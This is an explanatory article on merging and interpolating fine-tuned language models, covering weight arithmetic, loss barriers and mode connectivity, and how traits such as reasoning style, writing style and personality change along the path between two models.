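# Where behavioural traits sit in the weights of merged and interpolated language models

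## Weights, fine-tuning and the mixing of two models

Model merging combines two or more neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers learned in training. It needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than a single model. With large language models, researchers usually merge two versions of the same starting model that developers have trained further for different purposes, such as answering briefly and reasoning at length. The simplest method is to average the weights. Researchers can also change the proportions of the average in small steps, from all of one version to all of the other, and observe how the behaviour changes at each step.

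Developers merge models mainly because it takes little compute, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls merging a mainstream part of building language models. Merging also interests people who study how models work, because the path between two versions of a model is a series of models whose weights differ in a completely known way. If a behaviour appears at some point on the path, or only when certain weights change, that may be evidence of what produces it.

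### Layers, weights and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms the result at each position separately. Both parts mostly multiply their inputs by large matrices, whose entries make up most of the model's weights.

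*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic design, in which a layer has four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices, and the feed-forward part is four times as wide inside as the rest of the model. In a model of width d, each layer therefore has 4d² attention weights and 8d² feed-forward weights, so the feed-forward parts hold about twice as many. Newer models vary the proportions. Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about four billion weights, has 36 layers.

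A model's weights, listed in a fixed order, form one long vector, θ. Two models with the same architecture are then two points in the same space, so one can add them, subtract them or interpolate between them.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Subtracting the starting weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, Δ, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) named the task vector. Its entries tend to be tiny. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changed a weight by less than 0.002, while continued pre-training on large amounts of text could change weights by around 0.03.

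LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the form that Δ can take. The original matrix W₀ stays frozen and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts as all zeros, so the model is identical to the original when training begins.

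*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical sizes. At those sizes, one square matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries, while B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, so LoRA trains one number for every 256 in the full matrix. The product BA still generally changes every entry of W, but whatever the input, what BA adds to the output is a combination of the same 8 directions out of 4,096. This leaves much less to search when looking for where a trait sits in the weights.

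After training, one can compute W₀ + BA and store it as an ordinary matrix, so a LoRA model is also a point in weight space. To get a point on the line between two LoRA models, one has to average the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiplying produces cross terms such as B₁A₂, which belong to neither model.

### The line between two models

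Take two fine-tuned models, θ₁ and θ₂, as the endpoints of a path, and let the mixing coefficient λ be the share of the second. Interpolation makes the mixture θ(λ) for values of λ from 0 to 1. If both endpoints come from the starting model θ₀, with weight differences Δ₁ and Δ₂, then

θ(λ) = λθ₂ + (1 − λ)θ₁

= λ(θ₀ + Δ₂) + (1 − λ)(θ₀ + Δ₁)

= θ₀ + λΔ₂ + (1 − λ)Δ₁

Mixing two models is therefore the same as adding a share λ of one weight difference and a share 1 − λ of the other to a common base θ₀. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* and point out that θ₀ can be any model, because the two shares sum to one and the base cancels. This means someone can mix two models without knowing where they came from.

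Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, is more general. It adds weight differences to the base with whatever scaling factors work best, and when the factors don't sum to one, the result depends on the choice of base. Wu and colleagues saw this when they merged two versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Thinking version first writes out its reasoning and closes it with a special marker. They tested the merged models on AIME'25, a set of competition mathematics problems. When they measured the weight differences from the pretrained base model, the merged model produced the marker in 43.0% of responses. When they merged the same two versions but measured the differences from another Qwen3-4B release, the figure was 0.5%.

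λ can also be below 0 or above 1, which extrapolates beyond one of the two models. Scaling a single weight difference by more than 1 or by a negative number is also extrapolation. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When they instead subtracted the weight difference from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%. A random change of the same size left it at 4.8%, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, built weight differences for personality traits such as extraversion and scaled them by factors of up to 2.0, twice as far as fine-tuning had gone.

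All of this assumes that the mixtures still work as language models. The straight line between the two models' weights can cross a loss barrier, a stretch where the mixture predicts text markedly worse than both endpoints. Song and Zheng regard a shared starting model as the most important protection against such a barrier.

### TIES, DARE and SLERP

If fine-tuning raised a weight in one model and lowered it in the other, averaging the models largely cancels both changes. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses this in three steps. It first keeps only the largest fine-tuning changes in each model, by default the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign, plus or minus, with the larger total change. Finally, it averages only the remaining changes that have that sign.

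DARE, from Yu and colleagues, drops each entry of the weight difference with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change in a matrix's output the same. On several models, it could drop 90% of the changes, sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. DARE only thins out the weight differences, so a method such as task arithmetic or TIES still has to combine them.

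SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc instead of a straight line. The average of two vectors that point in different directions tends to be shorter than the vectors, and SLERP avoids this shrinkage by multiplying the endpoints by sin((1 − λ)φ)/sin φ and sin(λφ)/sin φ, where φ is the angle between them. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), which describes a popular merging toolkit, presents SLERP as an extension of plain averaging and credits it to Ken Shoemake, who devised it in 1985 for animating rotations.

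A model with four weights is enough to show the differences. Every merger in the table gives the two endpoints equal shares.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model θ₀ | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight difference Δ₁ | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Weight difference Δ₂ | +0.2 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Endpoint θ₁ | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Endpoint θ₂ | 1.2 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
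| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.20 | −0.95 | 0.45 |
| Task arithmetic, both factors 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| TIES, keeping the top half | 1.3 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| DARE, p = 0.5, then averaging | 1.4 | 2.6 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| SLERP, λ = 0.5 | 1.31 | 2.21 | −0.96 | 0.45 |

Fine-tuning moved weight 2 down by 0.2 in the first model and up by 0.6 in the second. Interpolation leaves it 0.2 above its starting value, a third of the second model's change, while TIES discards the −0.2 and keeps the full +0.6. If some trait of the second model depended on that weight, the two merged models could behave quite differently. The DARE row shows one random draw, which kept and doubled weights 1 and 3 of Δ₁ and weights 2 and 4 of Δ₂, and another draw would give different numbers.

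SLERP barely departs from the average here because the endpoints are only about 13 degrees apart. The two methods also gave similar results with the real models. Wu and colleagues found the thinking marker in 60.4% of AIME'25 responses after a SLERP merger and in 59.6% at λ = 0.5. SLERP would depart further from the average if applied to the weight differences, as *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) does. In the example, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are about 98 degrees apart, so the arc bends far from the line.

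No merging method is best for every pair of models. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged 240 pairs of seven-billion-weight models and scored them on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Linear interpolation was best for 96 pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. Their TIES is a simplified variant that works on the raw weights instead of the weight differences, so its result is weak evidence about the original method.

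Plain interpolation has a clear advantage for tracing a trait, though, because every weight changes smoothly with λ. Under TIES, gradually shifting the shares of the two models could flip the winning sign for a weight and make that weight jump. An abrupt change in behaviour might then be an artefact of the merging method rather than a property of the models.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

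A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and researchers measure it by success on a task. A trait is what a model tends to do. Its natural measure is the trait rate, the share of sampled responses that show the behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between competence and performance, older terms from cognitive science that go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "propensity" to mean roughly what "trait" means here.

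A model can have an ability it rarely uses, and the standard example is reasoning at length. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports something close to this. Steering a base model's internal activity on around 5 to 12% of tokens recovered roughly 76% of the performance gap between it and thinking models trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the ability seems to have been in the base model already, with nothing to trigger it. Recovery was far lower for thinking models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so the finding does not cover every way of training a thinking model.

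Mixtures can show the same split. At λ = 0.4 on the path from Instruct to Thinking, the Qwen3-4B mixture of Wu and colleagues solved 90.0% of the AIME'25 problems at least once in 64 attempts, exactly the Thinking model's figure. Yet only 1.4% of its responses contained the thinking marker, against 99.9% for the Thinking model. Counted this way, the mixture has the capability and almost none of the trait. (Its average success on a single attempt was much lower than the Thinking model's, 55.8% against 80.4%, so even "the capability" depends on how many tries one allows.)

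But the marker is not a very good proxy for the trait at this point on the path. In a sample response that Wu and colleagues print, the λ = 0.4 mixture is asked to choose one of three phrases. It writes a long paragraph of deliberation, much as the Thinking model does, but closes with a different special token, so the count scores the response as no thinking. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the mixture's responses averaged 6,492 tokens, longer than those of either endpoint, but only 1.6% of them contained the marker. So the mixture often wrote at great length but rarely closed its reasoning in the expected way.

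Other traits need different methods of measurement. Ilharco and colleagues ran a thousand outputs through a toxicity classifier. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with their instruct counterparts by annotating reasoning behaviours in 15,282 responses. Sun and colleagues interviewed their models with items from a personality questionnaire and had another model score the answers from 1 to 5, which gives an average intensity instead of a rate. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* warns that any single score of this kind depends on the mix of situations in the test. It adds that when situations differ in difficulty, such tests easily confuse the trait with capability, because a model may fail to show a behaviour when the task is too hard for it.

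Measuring capability alongside the trait helps show whether a method has removed the trait or just damaged the model. In the GPT-2 experiment, Ilharco and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic text. Toxic outputs fell to 0.0%, lower than with subtraction. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion, so it was not toxic because it could no longer write. Subtracting the weight difference raised perplexity only to 16.9.

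Researchers can use these tools to study how a trait changes along the path, including whether its rate climbs steadily with λ or stays flat and then jumps, and whether capabilities change at the same point. They can also study where the trait sits in the weights, such as in certain layers, in the feed-forward parts, or along a few directions spread through the whole model. Location matters in practice for a trait like emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, because a trait with a distinct location might be removable. The hardest question is what we can infer about mechanisms from either result, particularly whether a sudden change at some value of λ points to the part of the model that produces the trait.

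## When a straight line between two models gives working models

Mixtures of two fine-tuned language models usually work, while mixtures of two models trained separately from scratch usually don't. Researchers measure this difference with the loss barrier. There is no obvious reason why any mixture should work, because training produces only the two original models and no mixture is tested along the way.

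### The loss barrier and linear mode connectivity

The loss L(θ) is the quantity that training lowers. For a language model, it is the average over tokens of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives the usual definition of the barrier between two models:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [λL(θ₂) + (1 − λ)L(θ₁)] }

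The part in square brackets is the chord, a straight line between the two endpoint losses. The barrier is the maximum amount by which the mixture's loss rises above this line. If the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a solution found by training.

An earlier version of the definition, which *BUMP* (2026) credits to Frankle and colleagues in 2020, subtracts the mean of the two endpoint losses and applies only when those losses are about equal. If the endpoint losses are instead 1.0 and 2.0 and the loss rises linearly between them, the chord version gives a barrier of zero, but the mean version gives 0.5 because the worse endpoint is 0.5 above the mean. Researchers also measure barriers in accuracy, as the largest drop below the chord.

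### Why a shared starting model helps

Averaging the weights of two working models can produce a model that doesn't work. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units outputs relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x), where relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the network computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the two units, so that w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, gives the same function. Halfway between these two models, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

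Reordering the hidden units of a layer, and reordering the next layer's weights to match, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. This is called permutation symmetry, and because of it, two models that start from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same order. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have further symmetries. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list several, including reordering the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and rotating the coordinates in which layers pass information to each other. They trained such transformations for both models at once to lower the loss along the line between them. The barrier on Wikipedia text fell almost to zero for language models with 160 million weights, and a small barrier remained for models with billions.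 Much of the original barrier therefore came from how the two models had laid out their computations. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that widening the models could also remove the barrier without any reordering, so layout isn't the only factor.

Models with a shared start avoid most of this. In the classic experiment, researchers partly train one network, copy it, and finish training the two copies with the data in different orders. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated this with image classifiers. The later the split, the lower the average loss along the line between the finished copies, and the shared period could be quite short compared with total training. Presumably the copies keep the layout they had when they separated.

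According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), fine-tuned language models share a long training history and differ only by a last update, but this doesn't guarantee that any two of them can be merged safely.

### What happens inside a mixture

Low loss is a fact about outputs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at the layers in between. Write f(θ) for the features of a layer, meaning the list of numbers it outputs for a given input. Cross-task linearity is the claim that, at every layer,

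f(θ(λ)) ≈ λf(θ₂) + (1 − λ)f(θ₁)

In words, the features of the mixed model are roughly the mixture of the endpoints' features. This is surprising, because a network is a highly non-linear function of its weights. But almost any smooth function looks linear if one moves only a short way. Near the starting model θ₀, a small change Δ in the weights changes the features by about JΔ, where the matrix J holds the rate at which each feature responds to each weight. So

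f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ₁

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ₂

f(θ(λ)) ≈ f(θ₀) + λJΔ₂ + (1 − λ)JΔ₁

and the last line is the mixture of the first two. The argument needs small weight differences and features that don't bend sharply between the endpoints. The theoretical analysis by Zhou and colleagues points the same way, linking the effect to a flat loss surface and a short distance between the two models.

Their experiments covered image classifiers and T5, an older text model from Google. For each input, they compared the direction and length of the mixed model's features with those of a mixture of the two original models' features. Both matched closely, even though the two original models' features pointed in clearly different directions. In a small image classifier, longer pretraining improved the match, while longer fine-tuning made little difference.

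Cross-task linearity also helps explain the missing barrier. If it holds at the output layer, the mixed model's outputs are an average of the endpoints' outputs. The usual training loss is convex in those outputs, so the mixed model's loss cannot exceed the chord, which is the corresponding average of the endpoints' losses. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for endpoints with equal loss. The linearity can also hold between models fine-tuned for different tasks, where the definition of mode connectivity doesn't apply because the two models may have very unequal losses on either task.

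If features mix in proportion to λ, the network's internal state should change gradually along the path. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, found signs of this on the path from the Instruct to the Thinking version of Qwen3-4B. They recorded the model's internal state at the token that opens its reasoning, for 50 mathematics problems, and identified the direction in which the states varied most. Position along that direction correlated with λ at 0.974. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a sudden change in some smaller direction would barely affect the figure. One of the outputs changed much faster than the internal state. The table gives the outputs' averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

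| λ (share of Thinking) | Accuracy | Responses counted as thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% |

A gradual change inside the model can produce a steep change in behaviour like the one in the last column. Suppose the style of a response depends on an early choice between two tokens. The model gives each token a score, and if the second token's score minus the first's is the gap, the model picks the second with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). Let the gap move in a straight line from −10 at one endpoint to +10 at the other. Then p is 2% at λ = 0.3, 12% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. If the model always takes the likelier token instead of sampling, the choice switches from the first token to the second at λ = 0.5. The chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so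 one choice can set the style of thousands of later tokens.

### Regions, basins and strategies

The idea that fine-tuned models gather in particular parts of weight space comes from work on smaller text classifiers. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with about 120 million weights, on many datasets with different random seeds. They grouped the models by the direction of their weight differences. The groups matched the training dataset with 98% accuracy and the broader type of task with 90%. The direction was determined by the kind of data rather than the amount.

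Random weighted averages of five models trained on MNLI, a large language inference dataset, also worked, beating the trained models in 88% of comparisons. Extending a line between models past its endpoints quickly ruined performance. But Gueta and colleagues fitted a new output layer for every point they tested, so their results show that a mixture's features are still useful for the task, but not that the mixture works without one.

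Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, had already found more complicated results with BERT, another early text model. Their models also learned MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on it by answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. That shortcut fails on pairs like "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", and a separate test set, HANS, consists of such pairs.

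All the models started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same data, differing only in random seed. The five best and five worst on HANS were interpolated in pairs. Loss rose along the line between a good model and a bad one, forming a barrier, but there was no such barrier between two good models or two bad ones. This loss was measured on ordinary MNLI examples, which are not designed to mislead models as HANS examples are. Grouping a larger set of models by the barriers between them gave two clusters, one sensitive to sentence structure and one treating sentences more like bags of words. A dataset of paraphrases gave a similar split.

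Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of units that would remove the barriers and found none, so the order of units probably doesn't explain them. The seed also gave each model different starting weights in its small output layer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because models in the same cluster had different output layers too. Gueta and colleagues used fresh output layers in their tests and a different base model, which may be why they saw one region per dataset where Juneja and colleagues saw two.

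In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. They conjecture that two models are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for symmetries.

Lubana and colleagues tested this by adding a small box to images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The position of the box indicated the class, and networks trained on these images learned to classify them by the box instead of the photograph. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on images without boxes. With a low learning rate, the new model stayed connected to the old one and still depended on the box. With a high rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the new one no longer depended on the box.

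A network can still depend heavily on the box after fine-tuning on clean images. In one setting, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and the network was then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images at a medium learning rate. When each test photograph was swapped for another and the box was kept, the network still gave the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. A training method that deliberately raises a barrier between the old and new models reduced this to 8.75%, about what guessing would give. That method also trains the model directly to ignore the box, and both parts contributed to the reduction.

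### Tests on current language models

These early models were small classifiers, and modern language models are pretrained for much longer. Even so, a shared start does not always remove the barrier. In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune each of three models of eight or nine billion weights twice, once on English examples and once on the same examples in another language. They then measured performance in the other language along the path between the two fine-tuned versions. Performance was mostly flat along the path for language inference and question answering, but not for mathematics.

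The result for mathematics rests on little data. Of 27 combinations of model and language, Lee and colleagues kept only the four in which training on the other language had improved the model. In two of these, accuracy dipped in the middle of the path. In the other two, it rose all the way from the English endpoint to the other one. Lee and colleagues count these as disconnected too, because they require the endpoints to perform equally well, but a steady rise is not a barrier by the chord definition. They also describe the path as a mixture of adapter parameters. If that means they averaged the A and B matrices separately, the cross terms could have caused some of the dips.

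Still, a dip in even two pairs is a useful warning. It seems to be repairable by training only part of the network. Training just the first third or just the middle third of the English version's layers on 500 examples in the other language was enough to connect most pairs.

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) studied a bigger change than ordinary fine-tuning. They took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and trained copies further on billions of tokens of mathematics, instructions, code or general text. They then interpolated between the copies in steps of 0.1.

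For each mixture, they plotted its score in one domain against its score in the other, such as school mathematics against reading comprehension. If mixing trades one skill for the other at a constant rate, the mixtures fall on the straight line between the two endpoint models. Mixtures above the line keep more of both skills than a constant trade would give, and those below it keep less. The table shows the pattern for pairs that include the mathematics model.

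| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Further tokens per domain | Further training as a share of pretraining | Mixtures compared with the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 100% | Below |
| 1 billion | 400 billion | 20 billion | 5% | Roughly on it |
| 1 billion | 4 trillion | 20 billion | 0.5% | Slightly above |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 20 billion | 0.5% | Clearly above |
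| 13 billion | 5 trillion | 10 billion | 0.2% | Clearly above |

As pretraining grew, mixtures went from worse than the straight-line average to better. Borodin and colleagues suspect this is because a complex structure develops in the attention weights during long pretraining. A simpler explanation may be that the two copies spent a smaller share of their training apart, falling from half in the first row to almost none in the last (fourth column). That would fit the results for the copied image classifiers and Zhou and colleagues' finding that pretraining strengthens cross-task linearity. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. Size also seems to matter, since the 7-billion model did better than the 1-billion model with the same token budgets. All the models come from one family with one training recipe. Training a single model on both kinds of data still beat every kind of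 mixture.

### What a flat path leaves open

Two models with no barrier between them may still work in different ways. Lubana and colleagues note that their conjecture doesn't imply its converse, because any two solutions of a linear problem can be mixed freely.

Suppose a model has to output the shared value of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the training data. One model learns to copy x₁ and another learns to copy x₂. Their mixture outputs (1 − λ)x₁ + λx₂, which is correct on every training example, so the training loss is zero at every λ. On an input that never appeared in training, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the mixture outputs 1 − λ. If outputs above one half count as yes and the rest as no, the mixture's output on this input flips from yes to no at λ = 0.5, while the training loss stays at zero.

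Lubana and colleagues think such exceptions are mainly theoretical for networks trained in the ordinary way. But the box in their images was designed to be far easier to learn than the photograph, and they suggest that two mechanisms of similar complexity could well be connected. A language model can fit the same text with many different rules of similar complexity, so a flat path between two misaligned models, for example, would be poor evidence that both are misaligned for the same reason.

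Loss is also an average over a large number of tokens, and a trait may depend on only a few of them. Suppose a trait depends on one token in a 1,000-token response, and the probability of that token falls from 90% to 10%. The loss on that token rises by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average over the response rises by only 0.0022. If one prompt in a hundred gives the trait a chance to appear, the average over all prompts rises by 0.000022, too little to notice on a plot of the loss. The test text may not contain any situation where the trait could appear.

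Task accuracy can miss a trait in the same way. Between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7, the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' Qwen mixtures rose by nine points, while the share of thinking responses went from zero to almost all. They infer that the two models are linearly mode connected from the cosine similarity of their weights, which exceeds 0.99 in every layer. That similarity mostly shows that fine-tuning changed the weights very little relative to their size, and it is an even less direct measure of behaviour than the loss.

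Lubana and colleagues' stricter test, mechanistic connectivity, requires low loss along the path on both ordinary inputs and altered ones, such as images with the box moved or removed. The equivalent for a language model is to sample responses at each λ to prompts where the trait could appear and count how often it does.

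## Traits and capabilities that change gradually along the path

When researchers sample responses at many points on the path, the average often changes gradually. The evidence is clearest for writing style and personality, where scores rise steadily as the share of one endpoint grows. Several capabilities also change smoothly, but they often peak partway along the path.

### Mixing five styles of writing

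In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) studied simplicity, formality, politeness, sentiment and humour. For each attribute, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B with LoRA, one on text from each extreme. They trained the simple model, for example, on short children's stories and the complex one on chapters of novels.

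They mix these ten models in two stages. The first works within one attribute. If B⁺A⁺ is the change that makes the model polite and B⁻A⁻ the change that makes it impolite, then the mixture for attribute i is

θᵢ(λᵢ) = θ₀ + λᵢBᵢ⁺Aᵢ⁺ + (1 − λᵢ)Bᵢ⁻Aᵢ⁻

This averages the products, so there are no cross terms. The second stage combines the attributes, using weights wᵢ that sum to one:

θ = w₁θ₁(λ₁) + w₂θ₂(λ₂) + …

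(The paper writes α for λ and λ for w.) Suppose someone wants a polite model with little humour, and sets w = 0.5 for both attributes, λ = 1 for politeness and λ = 0.2 for humour. The result is the original model plus 0.5 of the polite change, 0.1 of the humorous change and 0.4 of the non-humorous change. Even with λ at its maximum, only half of the polite change is added, so each attribute becomes harder to change as more are included.

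For every mixture, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis generated three continuations of each of 1,000 story prompts. A separate classifier for each attribute, such as politeness or humour, estimated the probability that a text had it. The attribute score is the average of these probabilities. It is not exactly the share of texts that show the attribute, because a single text can score 0.5.

When one attribute was varied at a time, all five scores rose smoothly with λ. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost linearly, while sentiment and humour flattened out near both endpoints. Four other models, including Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, gave similar results.

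The researchers also trained a set of models for comparison, each on a blend of the two kinds of text in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. On average, the interpolated model's score differed from that of the model trained on the matching blend by 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match was closest for formality (0.006) and worst for humour (0.105). For average scores, then, two fine-tuning runs and some arithmetic can roughly replace a separate run for every value of λ. Asking a chat model for a story with a politeness of 0.3, for example, worked much worse, and the scores barely followed the number in the prompt.

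The scores stayed fairly predictable beyond the endpoints, from about λ = −1 to λ = 2. Outside that range they became erratic and perplexity rose sharply, so the classifiers were scoring text that was badly degraded.

Changing one attribute usually had little effect on the others. To measure this, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis gave two attributes equal weight, held the first at λ = 1 and moved the second from 0 to 1. They then averaged how far the first attribute's score shifted from its starting value. Sentiment shifted most, by 0.038 when humour varied and 0.034 when politeness varied. No other average shift exceeded 0.017. The effect could also be mostly one-way, since varying sentiment shifted humour by only 0.003.

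A clearer problem appeared when the researchers mixed the humorous, formal and simple models. The simplicity score behaved as expected, but the formal and simple models also scored high for humour, so the humour score was lowest somewhere in the middle of the mixture. Across such correlated attributes, the scores went wrong only once the interfering attribute had a weight of about 0.4 to 0.6. Some of this may come from the measurement, because the humour classifier was trained on image captions and may not judge humour in stories very well.

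### Scaling personality up and down

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary chat model separately on ten subsets of a 100,000-dialogue dataset, one for the high and one for the low level of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They added each of the ten resulting weight differences to the original model at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0, making 200 models.

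The table gives the interview scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at full strength. The last two rows come from subtracting a weight difference instead of adding it.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait difference added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
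| Low-trait difference added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait difference subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait difference subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Between these extremes, the scores correlated with the strength at above 0.9. This rules out a single jump from the lowest to the highest score halfway along the range, which would give a correlation of 0.87, but the rise could still have been fairly abrupt. If it took place entirely within the middle fifth of the range, the correlation would be about 0.92.

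A bounded scale can also make a trait look as if it has stopped changing. The agreeableness score had already fallen to 1.33 at strength 1, and its lowest value at any strength was 1.1, but the text kept getting nastier. At strength 1, the low-agreeableness model's introduction of itself said it was interested only in people who could help it reach its goal. At strength 2, the introduction added, "you're just a pawn in my game."

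Scaling a single weight difference barely changed how well the models followed instructions, even at strength 2. Sun and colleagues also combined all five traits, testing all 32 combinations of high and low levels. They kept each strength to 0.4 or less because instruction following deteriorated when the five strengths added up to more than 2. With all five combined, the average correlation between strength and trait score fell to about 0.58. DARE, which randomly removes some of the weight differences, raised it to 0.65, while describing the desired personality in the prompt reached 0.83.

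They attribute the lower correlation to interference, since all ten weight differences point in partly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.3. That is plausible, but the smaller range must also contribute. With strengths of at most 0.4, the scores can change less, so random variation accounts for more of the differences between them.

The overlap also explains why, in the table, subtracting a low-trait difference gave a score below the original model's for all five traits, although Sun and colleagues write that it raised the trait. Subtracting the low-trait difference would be the same as adding the high-trait one only if the two were exact opposites. They have a good deal in common, probably including the habit of talking like a person with feelings, and subtraction removes what they share as well. Some of the resulting models answered the interview by saying that, as an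 AI, they had no feelings. So even when moving in one direction from the original model changes a trait gradually, moving in the opposite direction may not produce the opposite trait.

### When training goes too far

The path from a base model to its fine-tuned version can show whether training changed the weights more than the task required. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics or medicine, then tested them on that subject and on general abilities. The general score averages tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning. Full fine-tuning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics accuracy from 35.3% to 50.6% but lowered its general score from 47.0% to 34.2%.

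A model partway along the path will be better overall than the finished one if most of the benefit comes early and most of the damage comes late. Huang and colleagues often found this pattern, which they call overshoot, after fine-tuning on worked examples. Their most detailed case is orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the columns or rows of a weight matrix instead of adding a matrix to it. The table shows the results of weakening the rotation after training.

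| Strength of the rotation | Mathematics | General score (mathematics model) | Medicine | General score (medicine model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 35.3% | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| 0.4 | 48.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 46.9% | 44.8% | 49.2% | 45.8% |
| 1 (as trained) | 46.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% | 42.4% |

At 0.4 along the path, the models kept all of the improvement in their subject and lost none of their general ability. By this measure, training had gone well past what the task needed. Stopping earlier would not have had the same effect, because the checkpoints saved during training followed a different, less favourable course. Reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly raised the general score, so there was less to undo.

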